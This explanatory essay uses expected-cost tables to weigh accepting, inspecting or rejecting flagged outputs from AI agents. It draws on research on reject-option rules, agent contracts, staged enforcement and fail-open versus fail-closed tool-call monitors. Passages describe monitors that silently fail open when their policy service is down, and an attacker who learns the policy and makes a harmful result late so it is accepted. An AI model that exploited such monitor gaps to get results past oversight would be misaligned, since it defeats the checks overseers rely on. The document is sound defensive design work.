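The expected loss is *pL* for accepting a flagged result, *R* for rejecting it, and *i* + *pR* for inspecting it. Inspection always adds *i*, but the delegator then redoes the task only if the output is unfit. The formula for inspection assumes the inspector is always right.

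Suppose *L* is $200, *R* is $4 and *i* is $1.

| Chance that the result is unfit | Accept | Inspect | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $0.40 | $1.01 | $4.00 |
| 2% | $4.00 | $1.08 | $4.00 |
| 10% | $20.00 | $1.40 | $4.00 |
| 50% | $100.00 | $3.00 | $4.00 |
| 90% | $180.00 | $4.60 | $4.00 |

Accepting and inspecting cost the same when 200*p* = 1 + 4*p*, which gives a *p* of about 0.5%. Inspecting and rejecting cost the same when 1 + 4*p* = 4, which gives a *p* of 75%. The delegator should therefore accept when *p* is below 0.5%, inspect when it is between 0.5% and 75%, and reject when it is above 75%. In general, the two boundaries are *i*/(*L* − *R*) and 1 − *i*/*R*.

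If the delegator has not kept the output, it cannot inspect it, so it should accept when *p* is below 2%, the point where 200*p* equals 4, and reject when *p* is higher. At a *p* of 10%, keeping the output so that it can be inspected saves $2.60 per flagged result compared with this rule. That is $416 for the 160 flagged results in the earlier example, and storing those texts costs almost nothing.

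If nobody inspects the output, a flagged result with a *p* of 10% costs an average of $20 under fail-open and $4 under fail-closed.

### The reject-option rule

The version of this choice without inspection comes from pattern recognition, where a program can decline to classify an image instead of guessing. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based form. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for trading errors against rejections.

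If a rejection costs *c* times as much as an error, the program should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − *c*. With the numbers above, *c* is 4/200, so the chance must be above 98%, which is the same 2% boundary. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the program only needs to know which side of the boundary the probability falls on, not its exact value.

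*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies the rule to agents that query medical databases. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and withholding an answer to an answerable question earns nothing. Delivering an answer is worthwhile only if its probability of being correct is above λ/(1 + λ), or 80% when λ is 4. The rule is optimal only if the estimated probabilities are accurate, so the system corrects them before applying it.

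Language models are poor at making this choice unaided. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict outcomes such as hotel cancellations, then either act on the prediction or refer it to a person. Some models acted when they had little more than a 50% chance of being right, while others usually referred cases even at 90%. Models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as a referral, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct choices from 64.7% to 87.1%. A delegator can avoid much of this problem by setting the boundaries in code and estimating *p* from past results rather than the delegate's confidence.

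### Where the comparison breaks down

A delegator that has just written a contract does not know *p*. It can estimate *p* by reviewing a sample of preserved outputs, but very small values are hard to establish. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.5%, it would need to review about 600 flagged results in a row and find none unfit. In this example, a rough estimate will often do, because inspection is the best choice over a wide range of *p* that includes both 5% and 50%.

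Inspectors also miss some unfit results. If they miss one in ten, the average cost of inspection rises to 1 + *p*(0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 200), or 1 + 23.6*p*. Rejecting is then cheaper once *p* exceeds about 13%, instead of 75%, so a hurried review may be worse than none. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a related result for an agent that can hand its work to a more capable one. If a handover costs $1, an error costs $200, and the second agent is right 95% of the time, then the first agent should hand over its finished answer only when its own chance of being right is below 94.5%.

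*R* is also easy to underestimate. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses systems that retry until a check accepts the result. If the check accepts a share *s* of attempts, a finished step takes 1/*s* attempts on average. At $3 per attempt, *R* is $4 if the check accepts three attempts in four, but $6 if false rejections reduce that to one in two. The new result may also be unfit without anyone noticing, and a 2% chance of that $200 loss adds another $4 to *R*.

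The comparison treats each result separately, but errors often come in groups. A retry may repeat the original mistake, and one wrong exchange rate can cause errors in a hundred reports on the same day. If a faulty validator flags everything, the reviewers fall behind and *i* rises for every result.

Some losses can't be sensibly estimated, such as the *L* for publishing patients' records. An average loss is also a poor guide for a company that one bad result would bankrupt. In such cases, the delegator should use a fixed prohibition, preferably one that takes effect before the harm occurs.

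Past frequencies are also a poor guide when somebody is trying to get a bad result accepted. An attacker who learns that the delegator always accepts late work can make the harmful result late. *p* then depends on the policy, so the old estimate no longer holds.

### Four flagged results

The next table applies the comparison to four cases. The inputs are assumptions, chosen to show how the answer changes.

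| Flagged result | *p* | *L* | *R* | *i* | Accept | Inspect | Reject | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token overrun on a five-cent summary | 5% | $0.50 | $0.05 | $1 | $0.03 | $1.00 | $0.05 | Accept |
| Missing required field | 95% | $200 | $4 | $1 | $190.00 | $4.80 | $4.00 | Reject |
| Unsupported figure in a financial report | 50% | $200 | $4 | $1 | $100.00 | $3.00 | $4.00 | Inspect |
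| Command about to run | 2% | $10,000 | $4 | $1 | $200.00 | $1.08 | $4.00 | Inspect |

A minute of a person's time costs more than a new summary, so the overrun isn't worth inspecting. The delegator should accept the summary and record the violation, while keeping a separate cap on total spending. But a tenfold overrun may mean that the delegate was stuck in a loop. If that raised *p* above 10%, rejection would be cheaper.

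If a result lacks a field that the next program needs to run, such as a revenue figure, the delegator should reject it and name the field in the retry. The result is almost certainly unfit, and the missing field hardly needs inspection because the validator has already found what is wrong. The contract should not require a field that the next program never reads.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) provides some evidence about *p* for the unsupported figure. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where particular functions and classes were in 16 software projects. A check flagged any answer containing a name, file path or number that had not appeared in the output of the agent's tools. With the ordinary prompt, about 50% of the flagged answers from the two larger models were wrong, and 84% of those from the smallest. At the costs in the table, the delegator should inspect the larger models'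 flagged answers and reject the smallest model's.

These rates may not carry over to financial reports. The check also flagged every answer from one of the larger models, Qwen3.5-397B, so a flag didn't help distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. An inspector can look up a report's figure in the company's filing, which is probably quicker than finding out why the model wrote it.

A system needs to check a command before running it. *CATWAY* (2026), a system that lets robots execute a command, ask about it or refuse it, assigns a penalty of 20 to executing an unsafe command and 4 to refusing a clear one. The penalty for asking is 1 if the command is clear and 2 if it is unsafe. If every command were either clear or unsafe, the robot should execute when the chance of danger is below about 5%, ask up to 60%, and refuse above that.

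Refusing a command can cause damage too. Suppose an agent has withdrawn money from one account and a rule blocks the deposit into the other. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping partway through such a procedure can leave a system in an inconsistent state. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a recovery process that records what each tool has changed, then retries, finds an alternative or reverses the earlier effect. For commands, *R* includes the work of recovery.

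### A policy for each condition

One contract could easily include all four conditions, and the best response differs between them. Failing closed on every condition would throw away good summaries over a few cents, while failing open on every condition would let the command run. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) makes a similar point about classifiers. Chow's single threshold is no longer the best when the probability estimates contain errors, and separate thresholds for different classes of data do better.

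*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) borrows the distinction between hard and soft constraints from real-time computing. Breaking a hard constraint ends the task, while breaking a soft one lets the work continue at lower quality. A delegator can apply this to results by rejecting any that break a hard condition and accepting, with a record, those that break only soft ones.

In Ye and Tan's format, exceeding any resource or time limit ends the contract. The success criteria have weights, and the delegate succeeds if the weights of the criteria it meets add up to at least a set threshold. Suppose the summary's criteria are revenue figures (0.5), no speculative projections (0.3) and at most 300 words (0.2), with a threshold of 0.8. A 900-word summary that meets the other two criteria scores 0.8 and passes, but one that lacks only revenue figures scores 0.5 and fails. When the weights add up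 to 1, any criterion that weighs more than 1 minus the threshold is effectively a hard condition. Revenue figures and the ban on projections are therefore compulsory here, but somebody reading the weights might not notice, so it is clearer to list hard conditions separately.

Ye and Tan ran four experiments with Gemini 2.5 models:

| Task | What the contract added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 coding problems, with one agent writing and another reviewing | 50,000 tokens and three rounds, instead of six rounds and no token limit | 90% fewer tokens; 52.9% solved instead of 60.0% |
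| 50 research topics, with three agents in sequence | A share of the budget for each agent | Allocations never exceeded the total; the monitor halted one runaway agent |
| 50 logic puzzles | Three combinations of time limit and reasoning effort | 70% solved in the quickest mode, 86% in the slowest |
| 24 crisis messages | A quality threshold and a limit on rounds | 23% fewer tokens at similar quality |

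The first result is good evidence that limits stop runaway token use. Usage without a contract varied so widely that a few enormous runs probably account for much of the 90%. Ye and Tan report that the drop in solved problems, from 42 to 37, was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

Even a hard limit can take effect late, because software learns how many tokens a model call used only when the call ends. The runaway research agent had therefore used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the monitor halted it. A limit can also cause failures, as it did in the puzzles, where 30% of attempts in the quickest mode failed and 26% ran out of time. None of the experiments compared accepting a finished result that broke its contract with rejecting it.

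Elkoussy and Perez assign each rule a severity level, which determines whether a violation is logged, prompts corrective feedback, or is blocked. They tested two kinds of enforcement on seven models that had to call tools in a prescribed order. The first blocked a bad call and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it unchanged. The second ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Average compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.76 without enforcement, 0.85 with blocking and warnings, and 0.75 when repeated violations ended the run. Three models did worse under termination than with no enforcement, because a stopped agent cannot correct itself. Rejection seems to work better when the agent can try again than when the task ends, though the size of the effect may differ in real work because the tools in this test only did arithmetic.

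Conditions that code can check are the easiest to enforce strictly. Weng and colleagues found 268 such conditions, including limits on the length of a list, that programs stated only in a prompt.

### Logging before enforcing

A delegator can learn how a condition performs before letting it reject anything:

1. The validator checks every result, but the delegator accepts them all and logs which ones it would have rejected.
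2. A reviewer reads a sample of the flagged results for each condition and notes how many were fit for use. This gives an estimate of *p* and exposes badly written conditions.
3. The delegator starts to enforce the conditions for which rejection is cheaper, and keeps logging the rest.

The third step does not require a low rate of false rejections. If accepting an unfit result loses $200 and redoing the task costs $4, rejecting is cheaper even if 95 of every 100 flagged results are fit. But people may lose patience with a condition that flags so many fit results, and start to override it without checking the results.

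Web developers have long worked this way. A website can send browsers a Content Security Policy, which lists the sources a page may load scripts and other content from. In report-only mode, the browser reports violations without blocking them, so the developer can find out what enforcing the policy would break.

Kubernetes administrators can do the same with the Warn and Audit settings. They choose these settings for each link between a rule and a part of the cluster, so they can deny violations in a test environment while only auditing them in production. Kubernetes (2021) lists the lack of such modes as one reason its earlier mechanism for restricting containers was hard to turn on. Kubernetes' *Enforcing Pod Security Standards* recommends the replacement's audit and warn modes for gathering information without breaking existing work.

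*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a trial of this approach with an AI system that writes daily digests. A new checker looked for errors disguised as normal content. On its first run, it wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources shared, which would have caused a false alarm every day. Wu fixed the rule and logged 26 days without a flag.

Before looking at the log, Wu had set three criteria for moving to enforcement: no unfixed pattern of false alarms, either a confirmed catch or a clean period, and almost no cost on quiet days. Under enforcement, the checker's findings would lower quality scores and alert a person, but would not block digests. While preparing to turn enforcement on, Wu found that the setting never reached the program, so the change would have done nothing. A second fault kept the findings out of the scores on the first day. The checker then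 flagged nothing in 12 days of enforcement, so the trial shows that turning enforcement on was harmless, but not that the checker catches new errors. A delegator should test the setting with a deliberately bad result.

An operator should also check what happens when the validator is unavailable. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes a system for controlling agents' tool calls that has an "observe" mode for trying out a policy and an "enforce" mode for applying it. A separate setting controls what happens when no decision is available, and by default the call goes ahead with an alert. If an operator switches to "enforce" but leaves that setting at its default, the system still fails open when the policy service is down.

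The main risk of staged adoption is never reaching the last stage. *Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron et al., 2020) examined archived copies of 10,000 popular websites from 2012 to 2018. Of the 449 sites that tested restrictions on content in report-only mode, 251 (56%) never enforced any. Some may have had good reason to stop, if the reports showed that the policy would break the site.

Email has a similar problem. A domain's owner can publish a DMARC policy that sets how mail servers should handle messages that fail sender identity checks. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* counted 398,597 sites with such a policy in June 2026, and 51.4% of them only monitored failures. Report URI sells monitoring tools, and a one-day count can't show how long each site had been only monitoring. Still, both studies suggest that a log-only period needs an end date, criteria fixed in advance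 and a person who has to decide.

### The case for rejecting by default

A fail-closed policy limits the damage when nobody has estimated *p*. In the main example, a mistaken rejection wastes $4, while a mistaken acceptance loses $200. Preserving the rejected output reduces the loss from a mistaken rejection, because anyone who finds that the result was fit can still use it.

A fail-closed default also requires people to justify exceptions, and it makes mistakes easier to notice, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed about access permissions. If a team forgets to allow token overruns, it will soon see summaries rejected. Under a fail-open default, a team that forgets to make "no personal data" a hard condition may find out only after a leak.

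*PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that keeps confidential data out of prompts to coding agents, blocks a prompt whenever its classifier times out or returns an unreadable answer. The paper's rationale is that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer.

The drawbacks of failing closed can be modest. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that records each decision about a tool call before it answers. Across 17,810 calls made during simulated faults, no call by a fail-closed agent ran without a recorded approval. On one laptop, the service could handle about 58 decisions per second for a single customer, enough for nearly 300 agents that each make a call every five seconds.

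### The case for accepting by default

The argument for fail-closed relies on *L* being much larger than *R*, but in reversible work it often isn't. Suppose an editor reads every draft anyway. Spotting a bad draft and sending it back costs $3, and redoing it costs $4, so accepting a bad draft costs $7 in total. Accepting then costs less than rejecting until *p* reaches 57%. Even if a $1 inspection is available, accepting is the cheapest option until *p* reaches 33%.

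Rejection can also cost far more than a retry. If it makes the delegator miss a client's deadline and lose $50, the boundary between accepting and rejecting rises from 2% to 27%, with *L* still at $200. Fail-closed is therefore a poor default in a pipeline that cannot recover from a rejection.

A poor validator strengthens the case for accepting. If it flags sound results as often as bad ones, its flags contain no information about quality, and rejecting flagged results discards work at random. Accepting them lets the delegator see what happens next and learn which violations matter.

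This case depends on a record that survives and that somebody reads. Shaw's system shows one way to make the record survive. When an agent set to fail open gets no decision, the software saves a note to disk before the call goes ahead and sends the note to the central log later.

Fail-open is usually the better default for LDP's limits on time, tokens and cost, because exceeding them is weak evidence of a result's quality. This holds as long as the delegator caps its total spending and a late result is still useful.
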